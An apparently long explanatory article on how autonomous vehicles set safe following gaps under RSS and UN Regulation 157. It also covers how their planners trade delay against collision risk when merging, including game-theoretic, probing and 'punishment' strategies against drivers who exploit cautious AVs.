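Suppose the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The AV takes a moment to respond, during which it may still be accelerating, and then brakes to a stop. To avoid a crash, it needs a gap of at least:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

Here v is the AV's speed and u is the front car's speed. The AV's response time is ρ, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. The AV then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car is assumed to brake at a rate of at most B. The first two terms give the distance the AV covers before braking, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the gap the AV needs. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

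The table applies the formula to two cars travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h).

| | Cautious setting | Tighter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Response time (ρ) | 1 s | 0.5 s |
| AV's acceleration while responding (a) | 3 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| AV's minimum braking (b) | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Front car's maximum braking (B) | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| Distance at the initial speed while responding | 20.0 m | 10.0 m |
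| Extra distance from accelerating | 1.5 m | 0.1 m |
| AV's braking distance | 66.1 m | 35.0 m |
| Front car's braking distance, subtracted | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
| Required gap | 62.6 m, or 3.1 s | 20.1 m, or 1.0 s |

Raising the AV's minimum braking from 4 to 6 m/s² would by itself shorten the cautious gap by 22 metres. The AV may already be able to brake harder than 4 m/s², but under the rule the gap can depend only on braking that the developer has promised.

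The cautious setting is close to the one in Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which suggests starting values for the company's RSS software. Those values would require a gap of 65.8 metres here. Intel also mentions the German custom of leaving a gap in metres equal to half the speed in km/h. At 72 km/h that is 36 metres, which is between the gaps the two settings require.

RSS calls a situation dangerous when the gap is shorter than the formula requires. The AV must then brake at b or more, after its response time, until the gap is long enough again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that an AV that does this never hits the car in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. The proof relies on the gap being smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped.

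Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found cases where the gap is smallest before both cars have stopped, and added a condition to cover them. If the AV is faster and has better brakes than the car in front, it can hit that car while both are still slowing, even though the formula puts the AV's stopping point behind the front car's. The condition makes no difference in the examples here, where the formula assumes that the front car brakes harder than the AV.

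### Why long gaps invite cut-ins

Suppose an AV on the cautious setting follows at exactly 62.6 metres, and a 5-metre car travelling at the same speed moves into the middle of the gap. The AV now has 28.8 metres in front of it and must drop back another 33.8 metres to restore its gap. If it slows by 2 metres per second, this takes about 17 seconds. Meanwhile, traffic in the next lane passes it at 2 metres per second, bringing new drivers alongside the growing gap. Once the gap is back to 62.6 metres, it is again large enough for another car to move in as the first did.

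At 20 metres per second, the average gaps that drivers wanted in Bham's freeway study, plus a 5-metre car, add up to 53.6 metres. The cautious setting leaves more than this, and the tighter setting leaves well under half.

The tighter setting would not prevent every cut-in. A driver who took the middle of a 20.1-metre gap would have about 7.6 metres at each end, close to the median gap in front of Waymo's AVs in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*. *Analysis of Car Cut-ins Between Trucks Based on Existing Naturalistic Driving Data* examined about 18,500 cut-ins from recordings of human-driven lorries and found that they became more likely when the lorry left more than 23.5 metres. Lorries differ from AVs in size and speed, so this figure may not apply to AVs, but the study shows that drivers use long gaps in front of human-driven vehicles too. Many cut-ins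 in front of a cautious AV may therefore not be exploitation.

Dropping back 33.8 metres after a cut-in delays the AV by only 1.7 seconds, so one cut-in a minute would add less than two minutes to an hour's drive. The repeated slowing is probably a bigger nuisance than the delay, both for passengers and for drivers behind.

### Who has to make room

Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are too close lengthwise to meet the following-distance rule, so RSS relies on the sideways distance between them. If a driver starts to move over and that distance becomes unsafe, both cars must stop moving towards each other. An AV keeping to its lane is already not moving towards the other car, so only the other driver has to correct course.

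If that driver carries on, the AV must brake or steer away, provided it can do so without causing another crash, and must return to a safe distance. Under RSS, the driver is responsible for a reckless cut-in, but the AV must still make room. A driver who cares only about gaining a place therefore has little reason to mind being at fault.

At junctions, RSS lets an AV with priority keep going as long as the other car can stop in time, which is more assertive than always waiting. But if the other driver is coming too fast to stop, the AV must give way if it can. Drivers in Arusha commit themselves in this way to win their turn, and the tactic still works against an AV that follows RSS.

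### What the numbers assume about other drivers

An AV can't know how hard the car in front can brake. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that if the AV had to allow for a racing car's brakes, it would have to follow every car at the distance a racing car requires. The assumed braking limit therefore sets what the paper calls a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider the extreme case in which this limit is infinite. The front car could then stop instantly, so the AV would have to treat every car ahead as stationary. With the cautious setting, the required gap would be 87.6 metres, which would make normal traffic impossible.

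Koopman and colleagues list many reasons why the limit could be wrong. The car in front may have better tyres or upgraded brakes, or it may hit a boulder and stop faster than any brakes could stop it. The AV's own brakes may be hot, wet or worn. Two cars on the same road may also have different grip, if one is on cleared tarmac and the other has a wheel on ice. For two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, the team's examples of a safe following distance range from 1.4 metres, when the AV has much better braking, to 727 metres, when the AV is on ice and the front car isn't.

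An AV that assumed the worst case everywhere would be "quite annoying on the road", as they put it. They propose dividing driving conditions into many small categories, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill, each with its own limits. The AV could then follow more closely on a dry road than on ice. The proof holds within each category, but the AV still has to recognise which one it is in.

*SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how other road users will move, instead estimates limits such as maximum braking from their recent movements. This may make an AV less timid, but a driver who has braked only gently in the past minute may still brake hard when a child runs into the road.

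IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the engineering body IEEE, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers of such models must consider in a set of traffic situations. In RSS, one such assumption is how hard the car in front might brake. Writing it down lets others check whether it is realistic.

Developers choose the values under the standard, so both settings in the table could be compatible with it. A companion guide, IEEE (2024), describes how to choose values for a particular situation, update them as the situation changes, and check the results.

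### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

Some regulators set numerical limits. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and a barrier between opposing traffic. The human driver must take over when asked. The original version allowed up to 60 km/h, and the current series of amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h.

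Up to 60 km/h, cars and vans must keep at least these gaps:

| Speed | Minimum gap in seconds | Minimum gap in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 km/h | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 km/h | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 20 km/h | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| 30 km/h | 1.3 | 10.8 |
| 40 km/h | 1.4 | 15.6 |
| 50 km/h | 1.5 | 20.8 |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 | 26.7 |

UN Regulation No. 157 sets a minimum gap of 26.7 metres at 60 km/h and leaves higher speeds to national rules. That gap falls between the two that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) would require when both cars are travelling at 60 km/h, which are 49 metres with the cautious setting and 16 metres with the tighter one.

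If someone cuts in, that driver keeps the place, and the automated car must restore its gap at the next opportunity without braking harshly, unless there is an emergency. Harsh braking could force each driver behind to brake harder than the one in front.

The regulation doesn't expect the car to avoid every cut-in crash. It compares the car with a simulated driver who is competent and careful. If the simulated driver would avoid the crash, the crash counts as preventable and the car must avoid it too. The regulation offers two versions of this driver:

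| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Notices a cut-in | When the other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | When the two cars' positions and speeds suggest a collision |
| Time to judge the risk | 0.4 s | No separate delay |
| Further delay before braking | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Braking | Reaches 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) in 0.6 s, or 0.85 g once the other car is fully in front | Up to 4 m/s² for comfort and 6 m/s² at most |
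| Other car's maximum braking | Not part of the cut-in model | 7 m/s² |

The first driver reacts only if the time to collision is 2 seconds or less. The second anticipates trouble and slows gradually. Suppose the second driver is doing 60 km/h when a car doing 40 starts to move into the lane ahead. The model's formulas imply that the driver begins to ease off if the gap is under about 42 metres and brakes at 4 m/s² if it is under 29. Harder braking starts only below 8 metres. A careful driver in this model makes room early, much as a cautious AV does.

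The regulation also sets a test for cut-ins by slower cars that hold their speed. The automated car must avoid a crash if it could see the other car moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision exceeds the closing speed in metres per second divided by 12, plus 0.35 seconds. The 12 is twice the assumed braking rate of 6 m/s². The time to collision is measured when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. In the same example, the threshold is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of about 4.5 metres.

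These duties concern crashes and do not cover how often drivers may take the car's space. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list of amendments, shows four supplements since the current series, the last adopted in June 2025. It describes none of them as changing the following gaps or the cut-in models.

### Following the rule and still being stuck

A safe-distance rule limits what an AV may do but doesn't require it to move. The AV at the roadworks could follow RSS perfectly while waiting at the cones indefinitely.

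The rule can even keep the AV there. Suppose the AV is moving into the open lane at 8 metres per second, in front of a car doing 10. It must leave that driver a safe distance in case it has to brake. Intel's suggested values allow human drivers 2 seconds to respond and assume that they might accelerate at 3.5 m/s² during that time. The AV would then need 59 metres behind it. Even if the driver never accelerated, it would need 28.5 metres, so a 30-metre gap between cars would be too short once the AV's own length is included.

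UN Regulation 157 is more permissive about lane changes. Where traffic makes it necessary and no more specific traffic rule applies, the automated car may make an approaching driver slow down at up to 3 m/s². If it has had a clear view of the approaching car for at least a second, it must allow that driver 0.4 seconds to respond. It must also stay at least 1 second ahead. For the same speeds, this works out at a gap of about 9.5 metres. The regulation applies to different roads, but the comparison shows how much the required gap depends on what the rule guards against. RSS allows for the merging car braking hard to a stop, whereas this calculation assumes it keeps its speed.

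Neither formula determines when the delay is long enough to justify a smaller margin. That decision requires another part of the driving policy, which weighs delay against risk.

### Blame and risk

RSS also divides gaps into safe and dangerous without measuring how likely or severe a crash would be, so a gap one metre too short and a gap 40 metres too short both count as dangerous. After the cut-in described above, the AV is 28.8 metres behind a car travelling at the same speed. RSS classes this gap as dangerous under the cautious setting and safe under the tighter one.

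Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization*, the documentation for its RSS software, explains that a car with priority need not brake when the other driver breaks the rules. The full RSS model also requires evasive action, but the documentation says the software doesn't yet include this. An AV that relied on this software alone could injure people in a crash it was able to avoid, even though the other driver would be entirely to blame.

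Tighter assumptions also leave less room for error, because some of the space that looks wasted in normal driving is a reserve for when the assumptions are wrong. Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², well above the 8 m/s² that both settings assume. If the front car braked that hard from 20 metres per second, an AV on the tighter setting that braked at only 6 m/s² would hit it at about 10 metres per second (36 km/h). To stop in time, the AV would have to brake at 7.9 m/s², which might be impossible on a wet road. With the cautious setting, 4.6 m/s² would be enough.

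The same applies to people behind the AV. If it used the tighter setting for the driver at the roadworks, it could merge as little as 10.3 metres in front of them. That distance is based on the driver responding in half a second, but the careful driver in the UN's first model takes 1.15 seconds just to start braking. If the AV had to brake hard to a stop as soon as it merged, a driver who took that long and then braked at 6 m/s² would hit it at about 8 metres per second (29 km/h).

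## How the planner weighs delay against risk

A safe-distance rule excludes some moves, but the AV still has to choose among the rest. The planner does this. It is the part of the driving policy that compares possible moves, such as waiting at the cones or merging ahead of the next car. Many planners give each move a cost and pick the cheapest. A typical cost is a weighted sum:

cost = (w₁ × delay) + (w₂ × discomfort) + (w₃ × rule-breaking) + (w₄ × collision probability) + (w₅ × cost to others)

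Discomfort could be measured by how sharply the AV brakes, and the burden on others by the seconds the driver behind loses making room. The weight on each factor determines how much of it the planner will accept to reduce another. If the weight on rule-breaking is very large, the planner will almost never break a rule.

How assertive the AV is depends on the weights in this sum and on how the planner predicts other drivers will respond. The sum has no separate term for assertiveness.

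### One merge and a million merges

Suppose that merging now saves the AV 10 seconds compared with waiting for the next gap. The planner assigns a penalty of 1 to each second of delay and 1,000,000 to a collision. Assume also that waiting carries no risk and that the other terms are the same either way. Waiting then has a penalty of 10, and merging has an expected penalty of 1,000,000 times the collision probability. The planner merges if that probability is below 1 in 100,000.

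Small changes to the situation or the weights move this limit a long way:

| Situation | Merge if the chance of a collision is below |
|---|---|
| Merging saves 10 seconds | 1 in 100,000 |
| Merging saves only 2 seconds | 1 in 500,000 |
| Merging saves 10 seconds but costs the driver behind 4, which count in full | 1 in 167,000 |
| Merging saves 10 seconds each for the AV and five cars queuing behind it | 1 in 17,000 |
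| Merging saves 10 seconds, but a collision counts 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A person who made two merges a day, each with a 1 in 100,000 risk of collision, would expect a collision about once in 137 years. A fleet that made a million such merges a day would expect 10 collisions a day, and its passengers would save 10 million seconds a day, or nearly 2,800 hours. With these weights the trade is exactly even, because a collision counts the same as 1,000,000 seconds of waiting, or about eleven and a half days.

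A real fleet would have fewer collisions than this, since most merges are much safer than the limit. If the average risk were a fiftieth of the limit, the fleet would have one collision every five days. A single weight for all collisions also treats a scraped bumper the same as a death. Designers can avoid this by weighting collisions by severity.

The planner must also estimate the collision probability, which depends on its model of other drivers. This probability is the chance that the driver behind doesn't make room, multiplied by the chance of a collision if they don't. Suppose the chance of a collision when the driver doesn't make room is 1 in 1,000. If the model predicts that 1% of drivers will refuse to make room, the risk is 1 in 100,000, which is at the limit. If it predicts that 10% will refuse, the risk is 1 in 10,000 and the AV waits. Two AVs with identical weights can therefore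 behave differently at the same merge if their models of other drivers differ.

### Planning for other drivers' reactions

A simple planner first predicts where the other cars will go and then looks for a path around them. At the roadworks, it might predict a steady stream of cars with no gap long enough for the AV, and wait indefinitely. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "frozen robot problem". The prediction doesn't account for the possibility that a driver might ease off if the AV began to move over.

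An interaction-aware planner includes that reaction. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built an early and influential one. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers record people driving in a simulator and find the weights on speed, lane position and distance from other cars that best explain what they did. This technique is inverse reinforcement learning.
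2. For each plan the AV might follow over the next moments, the planner uses those weights to calculate the human driver's best response.
3. It scores each plan together with that response, using the AV's own objective.
4. The AV carries out the first step of the best plan, and the planner starts again with new sensor data.

Cars using this planner merged in front of human drivers to slow them down, blocked two lanes to make them move to a third, and backed up slightly at a junction to get them to go first. Nobody had programmed these moves as signals. In a test with ten people in a basic simulator, the moves mostly had the planned effect on drivers, though less neatly than the planner's model predicted.

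In that test, the researchers rewarded the planner for producing each reaction, such as a lower speed in the human's car, so the results show that an AV can influence drivers, but not that it would do so fairly. Blocking two lanes to move someone aside could well be aggression in the sense used here. The planner's objective doesn't distinguish a place the AV has a claim to from one it doesn't, unless designers add a term that does.

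### Merging as a leader-follower game

In the second and third steps, the AV chooses first and the human responds, which makes the merge a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game. In the chicken payoff table, the leader gets 10 if it goes, because the follower's best reply is to give way, and 8 if it gives way itself. A planner that treats the AV as the leader will therefore go every time. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh's overview of this research, describes the resulting driving as "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer".

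*A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging* (Yoo and Langari, 2020) uses the same kind of game to simulate how people merge. Each driver has an aggressiveness level between 0 and 1, which changes the payoffs. The merging driver decides whether to move over now, while the driver in the main lane decides whether to let them in. If the merging driver waits, the model plays further games based on predicted positions to test whether speeding up or slowing down would let the driver reach a better gap. The outcome depends on both drivers' aggressiveness, so a firm merge that works against a mild driver may fail against a more aggressive one.

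### Estimating how considerate a driver is

At many merges it isn't obvious who leads and who follows. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, therefore treat the drivers as choosing simultaneously, and have the AV estimate how much each driver cares about the others. They borrow a measure from psychology, social value orientation, which expresses this as an angle φ:

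utility = cos φ × (reward to self) + sin φ × (reward to the other)

At 0° a driver is egoistic and counts only their own reward. At 45° they are prosocial and count both drivers' rewards equally, and at 90° they are altruistic and count only the other driver's reward. At −45° they are competitive and count the other driver's loss as a gain.

Suppose that letting the AV in delays a driver by 2 seconds and saves the AV 10. The driver gives way if 10 sin φ is greater than 2 cos φ, which is true for any angle between about 11° and 90°. A prosocial driver or even a slightly considerate one would therefore let the AV in, but a purely egoistic driver wouldn't.

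To estimate the angle, the planner predicts the path a driver would take at each of many angles and compares these paths with the one the driver actually takes. The closest match gives the most likely angle. Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 merges by human drivers on a Californian highway. Their baseline predicted each driver's path by assuming that the surrounding cars would keep to their lanes. Modelling the merge as a game between egoists reduced the baseline's error by 5%, using the best fixed angle for each merge reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25%. Merging drivers were also more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of.

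The improvement is real, but the angle probably reflects what a driver is doing at the moment and may not measure personality. In one of the merges, the driver in the main lane looked egoistic while refusing to make room, more prosocial a few seconds later when dropping back, and egoistic again after the other car was in. People's characters don't change that fast. A driver who slows down out of nervousness would also look considerate.

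These drivers were also interacting with other human drivers. If drivers are less considerate towards AVs, as players in the American Trust game were towards an AI, an AV that relied on angles estimated from human-only traffic would overestimate how considerate drivers would be towards it.

Designers can also set the AV's own angle, a single parameter that controls how selfish it is. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that the AV could be prosocial in general and become more competitive during merges, as human drivers do.

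### Edging forward to find out

A planner that only observes may gain very little information before the merge. In Schwarting and colleagues' simulations, the estimated angle was unreliable until the two cars began to affect each other near the end of the lane. A human driver who wants to know sooner edges forward to see what happens, which is called probing.

Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, give the planner an extra reward for reducing its uncertainty about the other driver. As a result, the simulated car inches into a junction to see whether it can go. In one experiment, eight people drove attentively in some runs and played a phone game in others. The car nudged towards their lane, braked slightly in front of them or crept into the junction, and drew back if they seemed distracted. It identified distracted drivers more accurately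 this way than by only watching them.

Probing is risky because a distracted driver may not react in time. In these experiments, the planner's basic trade-off between safety and progress also sometimes brought the car dangerously close to the human's car, and even led to collisions.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) apply probing to motorway slip roads in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving*. In an evolutionary game, players gradually shift towards whatever works better for them instead of solving the whole game at once. The planner looks for a pair of choices, one for each car, from which neither would shift.

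Each driver has a style weight between 0 and 1. A high weight means that they care more about saving time, and a low one that they care more about smooth driving. The planner starts at 0.5, predicts whether the driver will speed up or yield, makes its move and checks the driver's speed. If it predicted that the driver would speed up and they didn't, it lowers the upper limit on their style weight. If it predicted that they would yield and they sped up, it raises the lower limit. The new estimate is the midpoint between the limits. (The paper's prose describes the first update the wrong way round, but its algorithm works like this.)

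In one simulated run, the AV accelerated about 2 seconds after the start. Half a second later, the driver beside it sped up to keep it out, so the AV dropped back and merged in front of a more patient driver further behind. When the first driver was patient, the AV merged in front of that driver. When all five drivers were aggressive, it kept slowing down until it could merge.

Across 100 simulated tests, this planner had no collisions, while a leader-follower planner had one and another game-based planner had six. The last car on the main road also finished slightly faster with this planner, at 9.1 metres per second compared with 7.9 to 8.8 with the other planners.

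These tests are far too few to establish safety. A planner with no collisions in 100 tests could still have a true collision rate of up to about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, researchers would need about 300,000 merges without a collision. The simulated drivers also followed a standard formula and kept the same style throughout. The planner's model assumes real drivers do the same, which would be wrong for a driver who gradually learned how far the AV would back down.

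### When the other driver doesn't yield

If an interaction-aware planner predicts that other drivers will brake to avoid a collision, it will rate almost any merge as safe. Mustafa and colleagues point out that planners which predict others' reactions to each possible move can be too aggressive for this reason.

In the earlier example, the planner merged because it expected only 1% of drivers to refuse. If 10% actually refuse, the AV takes ten times the risk that its designers allowed, even though nobody changed the weights.

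Training on recorded traffic can lead to this mistake. People mostly merge when the driver behind has already made room, so merging and yielding occur together in the data. A model trained on these recordings may treat merging as the cause of yielding, and predict that drivers will yield even when the AV pushes in front of someone who has shown no sign of making room.

Wrongly predicting that a driver will brake is more dangerous when drivers exploit the AV's caution. A driver who takes the AV's turn expects it to brake, so if the planner predicts that the driver will brake, neither may do so in time. If an operator made its AVs more assertive, this problem would be greatest where drivers had become used to the old, deferential policy.

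People also make driving decisions intermittently, whereas many planners assume that they continuously adjust to whatever is best for them. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023), nine pairs of people controlled two simulated cars approaching a merge where neither had the right of way. They saw the road from above on a screen and used only the accelerator and brake. The drivers made decisions at a few key moments and held a constant acceleration in between. An AV that edges forward and sees no reaction for half a second therefore can't tell whether the driver has refused to yield or just hasn't decided yet.

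In this experiment, each extra metre by which a driver was on course to be ahead at the merge roughly tripled their odds of going first. In five of the ten uneven starting positions, the same side went first every time. Estimates of a driver's character are therefore most useful when the two cars are evenly placed. Collisions, which happened in 28 of 990 trials, were also most common then. The only penalty for a collision was a 20-second wait, so real drivers would be more careful, but the result shows that two people can misread each other even when both are trying to avoid a crash.

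### Keeping a way out

One remedy is to plan for several reactions at once. Mustafa and colleagues' planner generates many possible manoeuvres and samples several ways nearby drivers might respond to each, using a model trained on real traffic. It favours the manoeuvres with the lowest average penalty, including penalties for possible collisions. The planner probes drivers without a special reward for doing so, because a move that reveals a driver's intention early tends to have a more predictable outcome. In simulation, the method was safer and more efficient than planners that ignored reactions or didn't probe.

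Sampling can still miss rare behaviour. To save computing time, the planner draws a limited number of samples and considers only the most likely next movements at each step. The samples may never include a driver refusing to yield if that happens only once in a thousand merges, but such refusals matter a great deal when the risk limit is 1 in 100,000.

The AV can also keep an escape manoeuvre available until the other driver has responded. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for doing this. The planner prepares one plan for a driver who yields and another for a driver who doesn't. Both plans start with the same movements and separate at a set moment, by which time the driver should have shown what they will do. The shared movements must leave both plans possible. At the roadworks, the AV could edge towards the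 open lane as long as it could still stop before entering the path of the car behind.

Keeping that option usually means going slowly. With a reaction time of half a second and braking of 4 m/s², an AV travelling at 8 metres per second needs 12 metres to stop, so it must decide whether to merge before it gets any closer than that to the point of conflict. At 2 metres per second it needs only 1.5 metres, so it can wait much longer for a response before deciding.

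The planner also has to decide when it is sure enough of the driver's intention to act. Zheng and colleagues give 95% confidence as an illustrative threshold. With the weights in the earlier example, 95% would be enough only if fewer than one in 5,000 wrong guesses led to a collision. They also stress that, until the driver's intention is clear, the AV should stay prepared for both outcomes, even if one looks much more likely.

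An escape manoeuvre makes probing safer, but it doesn't guarantee that the AV can merge. A driver who knows that the AV can always back out has less reason to yield, as in the game of chicken. The manoeuvre helps most with drivers who are undecided or haven't noticed that the AV is trying to merge. Once such a driver eases off, the AV can complete the merge quickly. If a driver keeps coming, the AV has to back out and wait.

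### Policies learned from data or rewards

Many newer driving policies are neural networks that learn to drive by imitating examples, without an explicit penalty for each move. Their assertiveness depends on how the drivers in those examples behave. If those drivers usually let others in, the AV will tend to do the same.

Written examples can have a similar effect. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a project that improves a driving model and its data together, includes questions and answers about traffic scenes. One question is what the AV should do if a car on its right moves into the gap the AV was going to use. The answer is to let the car in and rebuild the gap, with the advice "Do not try to share the same small gap." This is sensible in a single scene, but a model trained on thousands of such answers could learn to give way whenever somebody contests its place, unless other examples show it holding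 its turn.

*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) shows a learned planner, BevAD, in simulated traffic. BevAD waits for passing cars before pulling out of a parking space and gives way to an oncoming car that has strayed into its lane. Giving way to the oncoming car is clearly right, since the alternative is a head-on crash. These examples illustrate what BevAD can do, but they don't measure how often it holds its place when it has the right of way.

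If a policy was learned by imitation, designers can't look up how many seconds of delay it treats as equal to a collision, but they can estimate the number from the AV's behaviour. If the AV regularly accepts a 1 in a million risk of collision to save 10 seconds, but refuses any higher risk for the same saving, it drives as though a collision were as bad as 10 million seconds of delay. To measure this, an operator would need data from a great many merges and good estimates of the risk in each.

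In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error in simulation, and designers choose the reward. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) bases its reward on social value orientation. As in Schwarting's formula, the AV's own reward is multiplied by cos φ and the other vehicles' by sin φ. Traffic did best when the angle was between pure selfishness and pure altruism. *RACE-SM* (2024) also includes the angle in its reward, for an AV merging from a slip road.

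A tunable reward makes the trade-off between delay and risk explicit, but the best setting depends on what designers want. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* compared several strategies for deciding when an AV should be courteous. In moderate and heavy traffic, egoistic vehicles kept traffic moving better and spread delays more fairly than altruistic ones with the same overall level of courtesy, but they were less safe. Courteous vehicles could benefit themselves too, especially in heavy traffic.

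Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning in which copies of the same policy drive with one another. It can produce millions of contested merges cheaply, including ones too dangerous to stage on a road. But the copies may learn behavior that works only with each other. If every copy yields to a car that edges forward, the policy will learn that edging forward always works, even though human drivers may not yield. Training the policy alongside simulated drivers who refuse to yield, hesitate or take advantage of an AV's caution would reduce that risk, if real drivers behave similarly.

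### How drivers rate a merge

Designers can't sensibly weight a planner's effects on other drivers without knowing what those drivers mind. Liu and colleagues present their planner as socially acceptable because it caused less jerky driving and less delay, but they didn't ask any drivers. In *Would You Trust a Vehicle Merging into Your Lane?* (Goto and Eder, 2023), 25 people wearing virtual-reality headsets drove in slow, dense traffic while a car tried to merge in front of them. The participants rated the car from 0 to 10 after each of 12 versions of the scene.

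The merging car matched the speed of traffic, signalled and, in most versions, dropped back slightly from the car ahead to make a safe gap. Participants trusted it more when it braked at 0.5 m/s² rather than 2 m/s², and when it started braking 1 second after signalling rather than 3.

Goto and Eder expected people to tolerate harder braking when the lane was about to end, but their results didn't support this. With 100 metres of lane instead of 200, participants trusted the gently braking car less, apparently because its preparations took too long. A cautious AV can therefore lose people's trust by hesitating near the end of a lane.

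The car's position before merging had no clear effect on trust, but it did affect whether the merge succeeded. Participants blocked the car more often when it signalled close to them than when it signalled nearer the car ahead. Goto and Eder recommend staying in the middle of the gap or towards its front, and moving over as soon as there is room.

The ratings are better evidence about the merging car's manner than about its firmness, because no participant rated a car that insisted on its turn. The car moved over only once the participant had left enough room, and merged behind anyone who refused. Higher trust may not lead drivers to give an AV more room, since it tended to go with smaller gaps in the Dutch road test.

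## Deterring exploitation without threatening a crash

An AV that always yields in time to avoid a crash can't make drivers fear one, but it can delay them. Cooper, Lee and colleagues tested this in an online game in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). If a driver forced the AV to give way in one round, the AV delayed that driver in the next.

### The one-lane bridge

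In the game, two cars arrive at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge, and the closer car has the right of way. Software drove one car, and a participant in the United States drove the other with the arrow keys. Each participant played 20 rounds and started closer to the bridge in half of them. Participants earned 13 cents per round, minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took to cross.

For 18 participants, the AV was always cautious. When it was closer to the bridge, it set off first, but it reversed off if the participant drove on too. For the other 37, the AV drove the same way until the participant took the AV's turn. In the next round, it went onto the bridge first and blocked the participant for about 18 seconds. It became cautious again once the participant respected the right of way.

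Cooper and colleagues call this a Stackelberg punishment. As in the leader-follower merge, the AV commits to a policy p and the driver chooses the best reply to it, r(p). The AV looks for the policy that will:

maximise A(p, r(p)), subject to D(p, r(p)) ≤ θ

With no cap on the driver's payoff, the AV's best policy is to cross first every time, even when the driver has the right of way. If the AV's only goal were to minimise the driver's payoff, it would block the bridge indefinitely. The researchers capped the driver's payoff at 2 cents. To enforce this cap, the AV must also delay itself, but it does so no longer than necessary.

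The researchers calculated the policy on a simplified version of the game, in which a driver earns about 12 cents by crossing first and 10 by crossing second. Taking the AV's turn gains the driver about 2 cents, or 4 seconds, but the punishment costs the driver 8 to 10 cents in the next round. Although the simplified game has only 16 arrangements of the two cars, its decision tree has more than 2.6 million nodes, so the method would need to be much faster to handle real traffic.

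| | Cautious AV | Punishing AV |
|---|---|---|
| Never took the AV's turn | 2 | 6 |
| Took it once | 0 | 14 |
| Took it more than once | 16 | 17 |

About 15% of participants never took the AV's turn. The AV drove identically for both groups until a participant did, so the researchers compared only those who took its turn at least once. All 16 who faced the cautious AV took its turn again, compared with 17 of the 31 who faced the punishing one (p = 0.0016). Punishment clearly reduced repeat offences, and most of the 17 who tried again stopped within a few rounds.

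Nobody played against a human-driven car that also reversed every time. The experiment therefore shows that people will take a turn when it is safe and benefits them, but not how many would have treated a human driver better.

Participants knew they were taking advantage of the cautious AV. Only 32% of those who drove with it called their own driving fair, while 91% called the AV's driving fair. With the punishing AV, 73% called their own driving fair and 85% called the AV's fair. The difference in how participants rated themselves is statistically significant, but the small drop in the AV's rating is not, so there is no clear sign that people resented the punishment. These percentages should be read with some caution, because 32% and 91% can't both come from a group of 18. All four figures fit groups of 22 and 33, which also add up to 55, so the researchers may have grouped some participants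 differently for the survey.

The punishing AV also sounded its horn while a participant was taking the AV's turn and throughout the round in which it retaliated. Cooper and colleagues found informally that without the horn, people didn't understand why the AV was blocking them. In exit surveys, participants mostly attributed their change of behaviour to the lost time. But no group experienced only the horn or only the blocking, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

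### Why the punishment doesn't transfer to traffic

Participants in the game were certain to meet the same AV again within seconds, but on the road, a driver who takes an AV's turn has usually driven away before the AV could retaliate. Four-way stops are one example. In 2019, the head of Uber's self-driving division said that drivers sometimes denied its cars the right of way there, according to Gizmodo.

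With the payoffs in the simplified game, punishment deters a driver who cares only about time if the chance of it is above 20% to 25%. An operator could try to reach that level by having all its AVs share a list of number plates. But an AV would still need to be in front of a listed car, in a place where it could hold that car up. A number plate also identifies a car, not its driver, so the AV might punish someone who had only borrowed the car.

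Blocking the driver would also delay other people, including the AV's own passengers. If five cars were queuing behind each of the two vehicles at a real bridge, an 18-second block would delay those ten cars by a total of three minutes, in response to a driver who had gained about 4 seconds.

The blocking policy also sends the AV onto the bridge first even when the driver is closer. In those rounds, the driver should go first, so the AV's behavior is more like aggression than assertiveness.

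Deliberately obstructing traffic may also be unlawful, and software written to do it would be good evidence of intent. But enforcement has lagged behind the technology. In a radio interview carried by WUKY (2025), a reporter said that California police could not ticket a driverless car, although the law was about to change.

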